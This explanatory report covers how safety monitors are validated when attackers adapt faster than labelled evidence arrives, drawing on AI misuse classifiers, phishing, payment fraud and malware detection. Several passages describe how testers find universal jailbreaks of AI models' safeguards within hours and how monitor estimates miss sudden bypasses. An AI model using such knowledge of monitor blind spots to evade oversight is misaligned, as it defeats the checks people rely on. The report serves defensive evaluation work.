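# Validating safety monitors when attackers adapt faster than evidence accumulates

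## What is a safety monitor, and what would it mean to validate one?

A safety monitor is an automated system that flags or blocks harmful requests, outputs or transactions. Online shops and card companies use monitors to catch payment fraud, mail providers use them to catch spam and phishing, and antivirus firms use them to catch malware. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, now use similar monitors on their most capable models, mainly to stop people from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

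Validating a monitor means showing that it works well enough to base a decision on, such as releasing a model or letting a payment system approve purchases unattended. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) frames the task as choosing metrics for how well a safeguard works and setting the thresholds that a given level of risk requires. The obvious metric is the share of attacks that the monitor catches. But that share depends on the attackers as well as the monitor, and the developer controls only the monitor.

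### What monitors examine and what happens when they fire

A misuse classifier is a model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that judges whether a text falls into a forbidden category. A jailbreak filter checks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In practice developers tend to build one system for both jobs, so it is more informative to distinguish systems by which text they examine. An input classifier examines the request before the model answers, and an output classifier examines the answer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first used one of each. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates the request and answer together while the model is still writing. Reading them together can reveal harm that isn't apparent from the answer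 alone.

Running a capable classifier over all traffic takes a lot of computation, so the same researchers put a lighter first stage in front of it. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first stage only escalates suspicious exchanges rather than refusing them, so a false alarm wastes little more than computing time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that company's most capable model at the time, describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation involves biology or cybersecurity, and a second model sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats and blocks anything high-risk.

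Some monitors assess whole accounts, since a user can spread a harmful project over many sessions in which no single step looks alarming. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to human reviewers, before it restricts or bans them.

Milder responses are more common. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, the system passes the request to a less capable model. If users turn this switching off, the conversation pauses instead, according to Anthropic's help pages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists further steps, from ending a session to calling in law enforcement.

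Fraud detectors are similar monitors, but with more people involved in running them. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision system that combines a machine-learning model with rules that investigators write by hand. For each purchase or registration, the system can do nothing, ask for further verification, block the request, or open an investigation. The rules are often stopgaps that investigators write when they notice a kind of fraud the model misses, for use until the model has learned to recognise it.

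### Error rates, and why most alarms can be false

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real attacks that the monitor catches, and the miss rate is the share it fails to catch. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Interpreting any of these measures requires knowing the prevalence, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

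Suppose that 10 million requests reach a monitor, that 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and that the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The rounded counts follow.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

This monitor catches nine attacks in ten and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, and yet 10,000 of its 10,090 alarms, about 99%, are false. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so a tiny fraction of them swamps a large fraction of the attacks. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the prevalence, the general formula is

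precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

At this prevalence, half of the alarms would be right only if the false-positive rate fell to about 9 in a million, some 110 times lower than in the example.

Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as monitors, avoids it by computing precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. High precision is much easier to reach at that prevalence than at 1 in 100,000, yet none of the models tested had both a miss rate of 25% or less and a precision of at least 70%.

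The AUROC, a popular summary score, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. It does not depend on how common attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of traffic, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision was 0.0040. The choice of harmless cases mattered as much as the prevalence of attacks, because several detectors flagged the harder harmless cases more often than the ordinary ones.

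How much low precision matters depends on the consequences of each alarm. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. A monitor's precision cannot exceed the prevalence of harmful requests divided by the share of traffic it flags, so if harmful requests were as rare as in the table, at most 2% of those flags could be right. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through.

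Developers choose the width of the margin and revise it. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to let more benign requests through, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. For the later and more capable Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity but still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fraud departments have less room for a wide margin, because a false alarm takes up an investigator's time or cancels a real customer's purchase. Tax and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue among investigators.

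It follows that a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate beside it. A monitor that flags everything catches every attack.

### Where labels come from

Filling in the table requires a label for each case to determine which row it belongs to. A label is a trusted verdict on whether the case was harmful, such as an expert review or a confirmed fraud report.

In fraud detection, Tax and colleagues name two main sources of labels. Investigators examine suspicious cases, which takes minutes to days. Card issuers and others outside the department send fraud reports, which take days to weeks to arrive. The label delay is the time between an event and the arrival of its label.

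*Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) describes how malware researchers commonly label files using VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from more than sixty antivirus engines. The engines disagree with one another, and their labels for a new threat may take 20 or 30 days to settle. Other researchers assume that everything in an app store is harmless. Because some of it is malicious, a model trained on such data will learn to treat some malicious behaviour as normal.

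AI misuse has no real counterpart to the card issuer. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot does not report it, and any harm may appear months later and far from the conversation. Developers therefore rely on expert judgement. To test the monitors around its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI collected borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team and synthetic examples. It then asked biology and cybersecurity specialists, along with its employees, to validate them. The system's recall on that set was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity.

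Even experts sometimes have to make a judgement about whether a request is an attack. Whether a card was stolen doesn't depend on who reviews the case, but a request for help with breaking into a computer may come from a criminal or from a penetration tester, a professional whom the owner has hired to attack the system. Anthropic puts such work in a separate category, "high-risk dual use", and observes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request seldom establishes either. Part of the uncertainty in any detection rate for AI misuse is therefore about what should count as an attack, and a bigger sample does not remove it.

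Labels are even scarcer because harmful requests are rare. At the prevalence in the table, an expert reading requests at random would find one harmful request per 100,000 on average, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow and difficult to scale. Reviewers therefore mostly read the requests that the monitor flags, which makes the labels selective. A team that reviewed all 10,090 alarms would learn the monitor's precision exactly but nothing about the ten misses, which are among nearly ten million unflagged requests. Blocking also leaves labels missing, because a blocked purchase produces no fraud report, so the fraud remains only a suspicion.

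### Natural and adversarial drift

Even a complete and accurate set of labels would describe only the past. Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in the relation between the data and the correct labels, and Tax and colleagues divide it by cause into natural and adversarial drift. Natural drift has causes unrelated to the monitor. Shoppers behave differently at holidays, the COVID-19 pandemic changed what people bought and when, and a redesigned payment page changes the data overnight. The inputs to a chatbot's monitor would similarly change when a school term starts and students ask for help with biology homework. Attackers cause adversarial drift by responding to the monitor. For example, a fraudster whose attempt fails modifies it until something works.

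Changes to a platform tend to be sudden, whereas fraudsters tend to change their methods gradually and occasionally retry an old one to see whether the defence against it is still there. These are only tendencies, so a developer who sees the data change cannot infer the cause from the speed of the change. Defenders also cause some drift themselves. For example, a better fraud check at login changes which fraudsters reach the check at payment.

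The difference in cause matters more for validation than the difference in speed. The usual way to estimate a detection rate is to collect *n* labelled attacks, count the *k* that the monitor caught, and report *k*/*n* with a margin of error that shrinks as *n* grows. That margin accounts only for random sampling error. The calculation assumes that the sampled attacks and future attacks are draws from the same population, and a larger sample doesn't make this true.

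The assumption fails when attackers change tactics, because a detection rate is an average over kinds of attack, weighted by how often attackers use each kind. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attacks of kind A and 45% of kind B, and 90% of attacks are of kind A. Its detection rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. Attackers then notice that B succeeds more often and use it more, until it makes up 80% of attacks. The detection rate is now 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55%, even though the monitor has not changed and the 90% figure was correct when the developer measured it.

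Natural drift could also change the mix of attacks, but it isn't directed at the monitor's weak spots, so it might as easily raise the detection rate as lower it. In adversarial drift, attackers shift the mix toward attacks the monitor misses. Tax and colleagues describe fraudsters who step up the attacks that go undetected and drop the ones that fail. Deploying a better monitor can start this process again.

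A measured rate can depend heavily on the sample. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model responded safely about 94% of the time on one set of severe biology requests. It refused 10.3% of another set, which attacker models had generated specifically to jailbreak earlier OpenAI models. Both tests measured the model's own behaviour with no monitor running. OpenAI rightly cautions that the second set does not represent real traffic, but the first set may not represent what a determined attacker would send.

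The same caution applies to repairs. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that technique, and an attacker who learns of the repair has good reason to try a different one.

AISI expects new methods of evasion to emerge while a system is in use. OpenAI reports that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity (single methods that unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour) in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 up to its launch, often within hours. The testers could see parts of the safeguards that real attackers cannot, so real attackers may take longer. Still, labels for new malware can take weeks to settle.

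The value of a measured detection rate depends on how two lengths of time compare. Adaptation time is how long attackers need to change their methods enough to alter the detection rate. Evidence time is how long a developer needs to gather enough labelled attacks to estimate that rate to a stated precision. If adaptation time is much longer than evidence time, ordinary statistics are adequate, because the estimate is still roughly true when the developer gets it. If adaptation time is shorter, the rate changes before the developer finishes estimating it. What can a developer still know about a monitor in that case?

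## How does the speed of attackers compare with the speed of evidence?

Adaptation time is hard to observe because attackers do not announce when they change their methods. Researchers have instead measured related times, such as how long people keep falling victim to an attack, how soon defenders notice it, and how many hours a skilled tester needs to get past an AI model's safeguards. These figures come from different fields and decades, and comparing them with a label delay takes some interpretation.

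### Phishing attacks last hours, and the fraud follows days later

The most detailed timings come from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to collect passwords and card details. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked these attacks through the imitated company's own web logs. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's servers, and some send the victim on to the real site afterwards, so the logs record the visit. The study matched a year of logs from a large financial services provider, from October 2018 to September 2019, against lists of known phishing addresses. It filtered out automated crawlers and used session identifiers to link many of the remaining visitors to customer accounts. The provider then identified which of those accounts later suffered fraud.

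The average attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Defenders detected it (its address appeared on one of the lists) about nine hours after the first victim arrived, when 63% of the victims had already come. As browser warnings took effect, the attacks' effectiveness fell to 72% of its earlier level one hour after detection, 44% after two hours, and less than 10% from about the seventh hour. Reports from the public were no quicker than the automated systems. On average, the first victim to report a phishing email did so 9.6 hours after the mailing began.

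Measuring a monitor's detection rate is harder than noticing an attack, because it requires trusted labels for the attacks the monitor missed as well as those it caught. If the label is a confirmed loss, it comes much later. Among customers who suffered fraud after visiting a phishing page, the fraudulent transaction came an average of 5.2 days after the visit, about six times the length of the average attack. The earliest came within an hour, and about 4% came after more than two weeks. These delays don't include the time customers took to notice the fraud and complain.

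Adaptation time depends on the monitor as well as the attackers, so 21 hours should not be read as the adaptation time in general. A phisher who moves the same page to a new address evades a list of addresses, but a classifier that examines the page itself may catch the copy just as well as the original. When Oest and colleagues grouped addresses by domain, the campaigns lasted 13.55 days on average, and the one with the most victims lasted 259 days. The largest tenth of the attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. The researchers also reported some of the big campaigns to the blacklists, and found that by the time the blacklists had added an address, the attackers had often moved to another one on the same server. These phishers adapted to a list of addresses within hours, but they might have needed two weeks or more to adapt to a monitor that recognised their pages.

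The study covers customers of a single company, and its method captured only about 39% of the phishing hostnames known to have targeted that company. The analysis also covers at most a week on either side of each listing, which keeps a few very long attacks from dominating the averages.

A companion study, *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), measured only how quickly defenders responded. The team built 2,862 harmless imitations of phishing sites, with PayPal's permission to use its brand, and launched them in six rounds over nine months. They reported nearly all of the sites to the main anti-phishing organisations, then checked at least every ten minutes for a week whether browsers blocked them. The fastest blacklists took about 55 minutes on average to block sites without evasion techniques. When sites used evasion techniques common among criminals, the average delay rose to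 as much as 2 hours 58 minutes, and the sites were up to 19% less likely to be blocked at all.

The researchers had built the sites, so they knew every label in advance and the label delay was zero. No other source of evidence is faster, but this one covers only attacks the defender already knows how to imitate.

The same experiment also recorded a sudden drop in blocking that had nothing to do with attackers. Google Safe Browsing, the blacklist behind Chrome, Safari and Firefox, blocked every plain site in May and July 2019, but only 64.8% in September and 98.1% in October. Microsoft's blacklist fell to 61.1% in September and also recovered. The likely cause was a fault in PayPal's system for finding phishing sites, which PayPal repaired after the researchers reported it. Because the rounds were a month or more apart, the data don't show whether the fault lasted for days or for most of the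 summer. A developer who collects labels only occasionally will have such gaps even if each label arrives instantly.

### Fraud labels take days to weeks, while fraud keeps changing

In payment fraud, attackers adapt more slowly and evidence also arrives more slowly. Labels from card issuers can take weeks, and the slowest come through chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. Card issuers set a deadline for these disputes, so the delay has a known maximum. In 2021 Tax and colleagues knew of no research that used this maximum to help detect drift.

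*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) used about 6.5 million records from a bank-transfer system, dated September 2021 to August 2022. Each record was a newly added account number, and the task was to predict whether the account would be used for fraudulent transfers within 30 days. Most of the fraudulent accounts were discovered within a few days. The bank presumed an account genuine if no fraud had been discovered after 30 days. The full set of labels for September was therefore available only at the end of October, and a model trained on it could go into service in early November.

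Tax and colleagues describe drift in fraud detection as nearly constant, and note that a rule an investigator writes can become ineffective soon after it is deployed. They also say e-commerce companies have enough computing power to retrain their models every day. The limit is the supply of labels, since daily retraining helps little if the newest fraud has not been labeled yet.

A developer who is short of recent labels can add older ones, but these may describe fraud that has since changed. Amekoe and colleagues tested this trade-off on data in which only about 0.1% of cases were fraudulent, roughly 540 frauds a month, or 18 a day. They trained XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on either the latest month of labelled data or the latest three months. Using three months raised the score on a measure that combines precision and recall by 22% on average. Even a model trained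 once on three months of data and never updated did better on average than one retrained every month on a single month. In March 2022, the model that was never updated also beat the one that used a moving three-month window, perhaps because some old patterns of fraud had come back.

For this bank, having too few examples of fraud did more damage than having outdated ones. The experiment concerned training rather than validation, but a developer estimating a detection rate must also choose how far back to look. The best choice depends on how fast the fraud changes, and a bank whose attackers adapted faster might have found the opposite.

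### The cycle of attack and response on a social network

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook defended its users against phishing, spam and fake accounts. It divides each contest with an attacker into four phases. In the Attack phase, the attack runs undetected. In the Detect phase, Facebook has detected the attack but is still preparing a response, which may include training a new model. In the Defense phase, the response is working and the attacker hasn't noticed. In the Mutate phase, the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it. Then the cycle starts again. The attacker benefits from long Attack and Detect phases, and the defender from long Defense and Mutate phases.

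The paper's worked example is a phishing campaign that began with a small set of accounts and sent messages to those accounts' friends. Some friends gave up their passwords, and the attacker then used their accounts too. The attack was growing exponentially within a couple of hours. The system detected it in hour 8 and began returning the stolen accounts to their owners, which brought the volume down. The company's own engineers chose this one attack as the example, and the paper gives no average length for any phase.

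In this cycle, adaptation time spans the Defense and Mutate phases, from when a new defence starts working until the attacker gets round it. The defence has a stable detection rate only during that interval, so evidence about its performance must come from within it. An estimate that arrives later describes a defence the attacker has already got round. Stein and colleagues said that training data becomes less relevant as attacks mutate. The same is true of test data.

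They also argued that speed of response can matter more than precision and recall. In their example, a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate that is ready today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, is better than one with a 1% rate that is ready tomorrow, when the attack has reached 100,000. This is persuasive where damage spreads from user to user, but less so for a monitor that guards against a rare but catastrophic event, because one miss may be too many however quickly the developer responds.

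Unlike banks, Facebook had users who supplied labels as they went along, by marking messages as spam or rejecting friend requests. It also tried to slow attackers down. Its system could show a suspected phishing account its own messages while hiding them from everyone else, so that the attacker took longer to notice the block. The engineers also preferred to base their classifiers on features that are hard for an attacker to change, such as network addresses, rather than easy ones, such as wording. Developers who cannot get labels sooner can still try to make attackers take longer to adapt.

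### How long the safeguards of recent AI models hold

The phishing data are from 2018 and 2019, and the Facebook example is older, so neither is a guide to how fast attackers move today. There are measurements for AI models from 2025 and 2026, but most of them record how long an expert takes to find a first bypass, which is a different quantity.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that an AISI team that works with most of the leading AI developers had found a way past the safeguards of every model it tested. For some models, the time this took rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also varied by subject, from about 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful content, presumably because developers had focused most of their protection on biology.

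In April 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank CNAS, reports that AISI got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks. Within days of the model's public release, US officials received reports of a bypass by other researchers, which Anthropic called narrow.

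News reports can make safeguards look even weaker. According to SC Media, at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red-team testing. Such reports are compatible with AISI's longer times because, as Davies explains, a universal jailbreak has to produce accurate harmful information reliably over many interactions, which is much harder than getting a model to say one thing it should not. Someone may get a single prohibited response within minutes from a model that resists a universal jailbreak for hours.

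Other testers measure money instead of time. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimates varied more than a hundredfold between models. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These costs cannot be converted directly into times, because an attacker with more money can run more attempts in parallel. More recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described that model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison indicates progress, but not how many hours or days either model would resist attack.

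All of these figures concern only the discovery of a bypass. A bypass lowers a monitor's detection rate only once it accounts for a noticeable share of real attacks. That can happen quickly if one attacker uses it heavily or publishes it, and it may never happen if a researcher finds it and tells only the developer. CNAS proposes that governments judge each jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Adaptation time for AI misuse is the time to discover a bypass plus the time for it to spread.

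The monitor changes as well. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and it said the searches would continue throughout deployment. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, repairs the weakness and tests again. This is good practice, but it means that labels collected before a repair describe an earlier version of the monitor. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking how well the final version held up.

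### How accurate can an estimate of a moving rate be?

A short calculation illustrates how these speeds affect a measured detection rate. The calculation is original to this report, and its inputs are invented.

Suppose a monitor's detection rate is about *p* and changes by *d* per day, always in the same direction. Each day the developer receives trusted labels for *n* attacks, chosen at random from all attacks that occurred, including those the monitor missed. To estimate today's rate, the developer computes the share the monitor caught among the labeled attacks from the last *w* days. How long should that window be?

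Two errors pull in opposite directions. One is sampling error. The window holds *nw* attacks, and the variance of a proportion based on that many cases is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nw*), which shrinks as the window grows. The other is staleness. The average attack in the window is *w*/2 days old, and since then the rate has moved by *dw*/2, so a longer window gives an older answer. The mean squared error adds the variance to the square of the staleness:

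mean squared error = *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nw*) + (*dw*/2)².

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the window with the smallest error:

*w* = (2*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nd*²))^(1/3).

With *p* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.02, the rate changes by two percentage points a day, so the fall from 90% to 55% in the earlier example, where attackers switch to a weak spot, would take about two and a half weeks. With 20 labelled attacks a day, the best window is the cube root of 0.18/0.008, or about 2.8 days, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 5 percentage points. With 2 labelled attacks a day, the best window is about 6 days and the typical error is about 10 points. The table adds two more cases.

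| Change in the rate per day | Labelled attacks per day | Best window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 160 | 1.4 days | 2.4 points |
| 2 points | 20 | 2.8 days | 4.9 points |
| 2 points | 2 | 6.1 days | 10.5 points |
| 0.2 points | 2 | 28 days | 4.9 points |

An error of 10 points is large for a monitor that is supposed to catch 90% of attacks. The developer cannot reliably distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%, which would let twice as many attacks through.

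Halving the error takes four times as many labels if the rate is fixed, but eight times as many if it is moving, because the developer also has to shorten the window to benefit from the extra labels. For a given *p*, the error depends only on *d*/*n*, the amount by which the rate moves between one labelled attack and the next. This is a tenth of a point in both the second and fourth rows of the table, so they have the same error even though one developer has ten times as many labels as the other. In the third row it is a full point.

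Suppose the developer wants a 95% confidence interval that extends 5 points either side of the estimated detection rate. At a detection rate of 90%, this takes about 138 labelled attacks, so the evidence time is about 7 days at 20 labelled attacks a day and 69 days at 2. Attackers who move the rate by 2 points a day can shift it by 5 points in two and a half days. Their adaptation time is shorter than the evidence time by a factor of nearly 3 in the first case and nearly 28 in the second.

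The calculation so far assumes that labels arrive immediately. If every label arrives 14 days late, the catch rate has fallen by 14 × 2 = 28 points since the newest labelled attack, so a developer whose dashboard shows 90% has a monitor that catches 62%. Changing the window or collecting more labels can't fix this, since even a thousand labels a day would only give a very precise estimate of the rate two weeks ago. When the delay is long, the number of labels hardly matters, and developers would do better to spend money on getting a few labels quickly. Statistical corrections for late labels can recover some of the lost accuracy.

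The bank in the study by Amekoe and colleagues could measure its detection rate fairly well if its fraud changed gradually. With 18 frauds a day and a detection rate that moved by 0.2 points a day, the best measurement window would be about two weeks, and the typical error would be 2.4 points. A label delay of a few days would add less than one point to that error. The daily change of 0.2 points is a guess, however, because the study does not measure it.

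### What the formula assumes, and why a sudden bypass is different

The formula assumes that the detection rate changes steadily, which can't continue for long. At 2 points a day, the rate would reach zero after 45 days. The formula also treats *p*(1 − *p*) as constant, which is reasonable over a few days but not over a month in which the rate collapses. Finally, it assumes that the developer takes a plain average. If the change were steady, the developer could instead fit a sloping line to the daily results and estimate today's value from it. This removes the staleness but gives about four times the sampling variance for the same window. It also assumes that attackers will keep to their recent pace, which they have no reason to do.

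Gradual drift describes much payment fraud fairly well, but not universal jailbreaks. A monitor's detection rate may stay at 90% for weeks while nobody has a bypass, then drop within a day once someone finds one.

Suppose it drops overnight from 90% to 40%, and that the developer has 20 labels a day, no label delay and the 2.8-day window from the example. One day later, attacks from after the drop make up just over a third of the window, and the estimate is about 72%. That is 32 points too high, even though the developer is using the window given by the formula. After 2.8 days, the old attacks have left the window and the estimate is right again, apart from sampling error.

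If this happened every 25 days and the developer repaired the monitor each time, attackers would take away 50 points every 25 days, an average of 2 points a day, as in the steady example. But unlike in that example, the estimate would be close to the truth on most days and wrong by tens of points on the few days that mattered most. An average error over the whole period would hide this, so a developer who reports one should also report the worst error and how long it lasted.

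When labels arrive late, the estimated catch rate can stay high during a sudden bypass and fall only after the monitor has been repaired. Suppose labels again arrive 14 days late, and the developer learns of the bypass from an outside report and repairs it after 5 days. During those 5 days the dashboard shows 90% while the monitor catches 40%. The labels from those days start to arrive two weeks after the bypass began, more than a week after the repair. The estimate then falls towards 40%, although the monitor is catching 90% again. A developer who relied on the estimate would feel safe during the attack and later look for a problem that had already been fixed.

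## How well do tests on past attacks predict performance on the next ones?

A developer who can't wait for labels on current attacks can use past attacks that are already labelled. Developers usually combine these with labelled harmless cases, train the monitor on some of the cases and test it on the rest. How well the test score predicts performance on later attacks depends largely on how the developer splits the cases between training and testing.

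### Three ways to split the same data

A random split assigns cases to training or testing by chance. A common version is tenfold cross-validation, which shuffles the data into ten equal parts, tests on each part after training on the other nine, and averages the results. A forward split trains on cases from before a chosen date and tests on cases from after it. A family split removes every example of one kind of attack from the training data, tests on that kind, and repeats this for each of the other kinds.

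Random splits are a poor way to test monitors against attacks that change. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a monitor trained on one member of a family will often recognise the rest. Suppose the data contain three members of a family that first appeared in November. If one is in the test part of a tenfold split, the chance that both of the others are in the same part is about 1 in 100. In the other 99 cases, the monitor has trained on at least one close relative of the program it is tested on. A monitor running in early November would have had no relatives to train on, because none had appeared yet. The score from a random split therefore measures how well the monitor recognises variants of attacks in its training data.

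A forward split removes this advantage if the dates are right. Strictly, the split should also account for label delay, since a label that arrived in March could not have helped train a monitor in January. This is easy to overlook because all the labels are in the database by the time anyone runs the test.

Splitting attacks by family doesn't require dates. It estimates how well the monitor would perform against a kind of attack that is new to it, and the estimate depends on how much the families differ.

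### Malware detectors tested forward in time

The best-known measurement of the gap between random and forward splits is *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), which re-evaluated two prominent malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Its main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Researchers in the field had published F1 scores as high as 0.99. The forward split trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

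| Split | Malware in training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (tenfold) | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Forward in time | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random (tenfold) | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Forward in time | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When tested with a realistic share of malware, DREBIN lost about a third of its score and MaMaDroid lost more than half. Most of the loss came from missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN detected an average of 48% of malware and MaMaDroid 20%, while precision averaged above 70% for both.

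An unrealistic prevalence can hide drift completely. The forward split lowers the scores in the upper half of the table but barely lowers them in the lower half, where 90% of the apps are malicious. At that prevalence, a classifier that flagged every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a detection rate of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.95. The scores in the last row are no better than that.

Pendlebury and colleagues drew up three rules for a fair test. Every training case must be older than every test case. Malicious and harmless cases must come from the same period, because otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones. And the test data must contain a realistic share of malware. They also proposed a summary score, the area under time (AUT), which averages a monthly measure *f* over *N* months:

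AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2, summed over *k* from 1 to *N* − 1.

The forward split also changed which classifier looked best. On random splits, DREBIN and a third classifier, based on deep learning, performed about equally well. Over 24 months the deep-learning classifier had the higher AUT, 0.64 against 0.58, although DREBIN was better for the first few months. A developer might therefore reasonably choose DREBIN if they retrain every quarter, but not if they retrain every two years.

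When the researchers retrained DREBIN every month on all the newly labelled apps, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.82. Outdated training data therefore explains much of the drop, but even with monthly retraining DREBIN did worse than it had on the random split. The antivirus verdicts used as labels can take about a year to settle. The researchers ended their data in 2016 to allow for this, but a developer retraining in 2015 would have had to use less settled verdicts and would probably have got worse results. The malware writers were unlikely to be trying to defeat two research prototypes, so little of the drop was a response to the classifiers themselves.

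Later work has made forward splits look less conclusive. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android datasets that both obeyed the three rules. All five detectors scored higher on one dataset than on the other, even over the same years. Scores also depended on the years chosen. On one dataset, a detector called MalScan had an AUT of 0.45 when trained on 2014 and tested on 2015, and 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. It beat DREBIN on that last split after losing to it on the three earlier ones. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and the spread over several forward splits. MalScan's mean was 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so reporting only the 0.83 would overstate its typical performance.

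The researchers also found that detectors can learn where an app came from. The strongest detector scored 0.94 when harmless apps came from one group of app stores and malware from another, but only 0.08 when the sources were swapped in the test data. Of the published datasets they surveyed, 95% failed to meet at least three of their recommendations.

Decay can also be much slower than in the 2018 results. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested newer malware detectors on files first seen between June 2023 and December 2024. The F1 score of EMBER, one of the comparison detectors, fell from 0.948 on the oldest quarter of the test files to 0.905 on the newest. Because decay rates differ even between datasets in the same field, a developer cannot assume that a rate measured elsewhere will apply to their own monitor.

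In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, a roughly 27-fold increase. Retraining the detector every week on its own outputs, with no new human labels, kept the miss rate at 0.3%, because the jailbreaks people shared online changed slowly enough for each version to detect most of the next batch. The study explicitly assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so its results measure how performance changes over time without such adaptation.

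Many developers could not run such a test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks have no usable dates, and that no way of splitting a single snapshot can reveal drift.

### Leaving out a whole family

If attacks are undated, a developer can hold out groups of them instead. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. A classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. This means the chance that the classifier rates a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

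The cause resembles the app-store problem. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Several standard remedies, such as reweighting the samples, did not close the gap.

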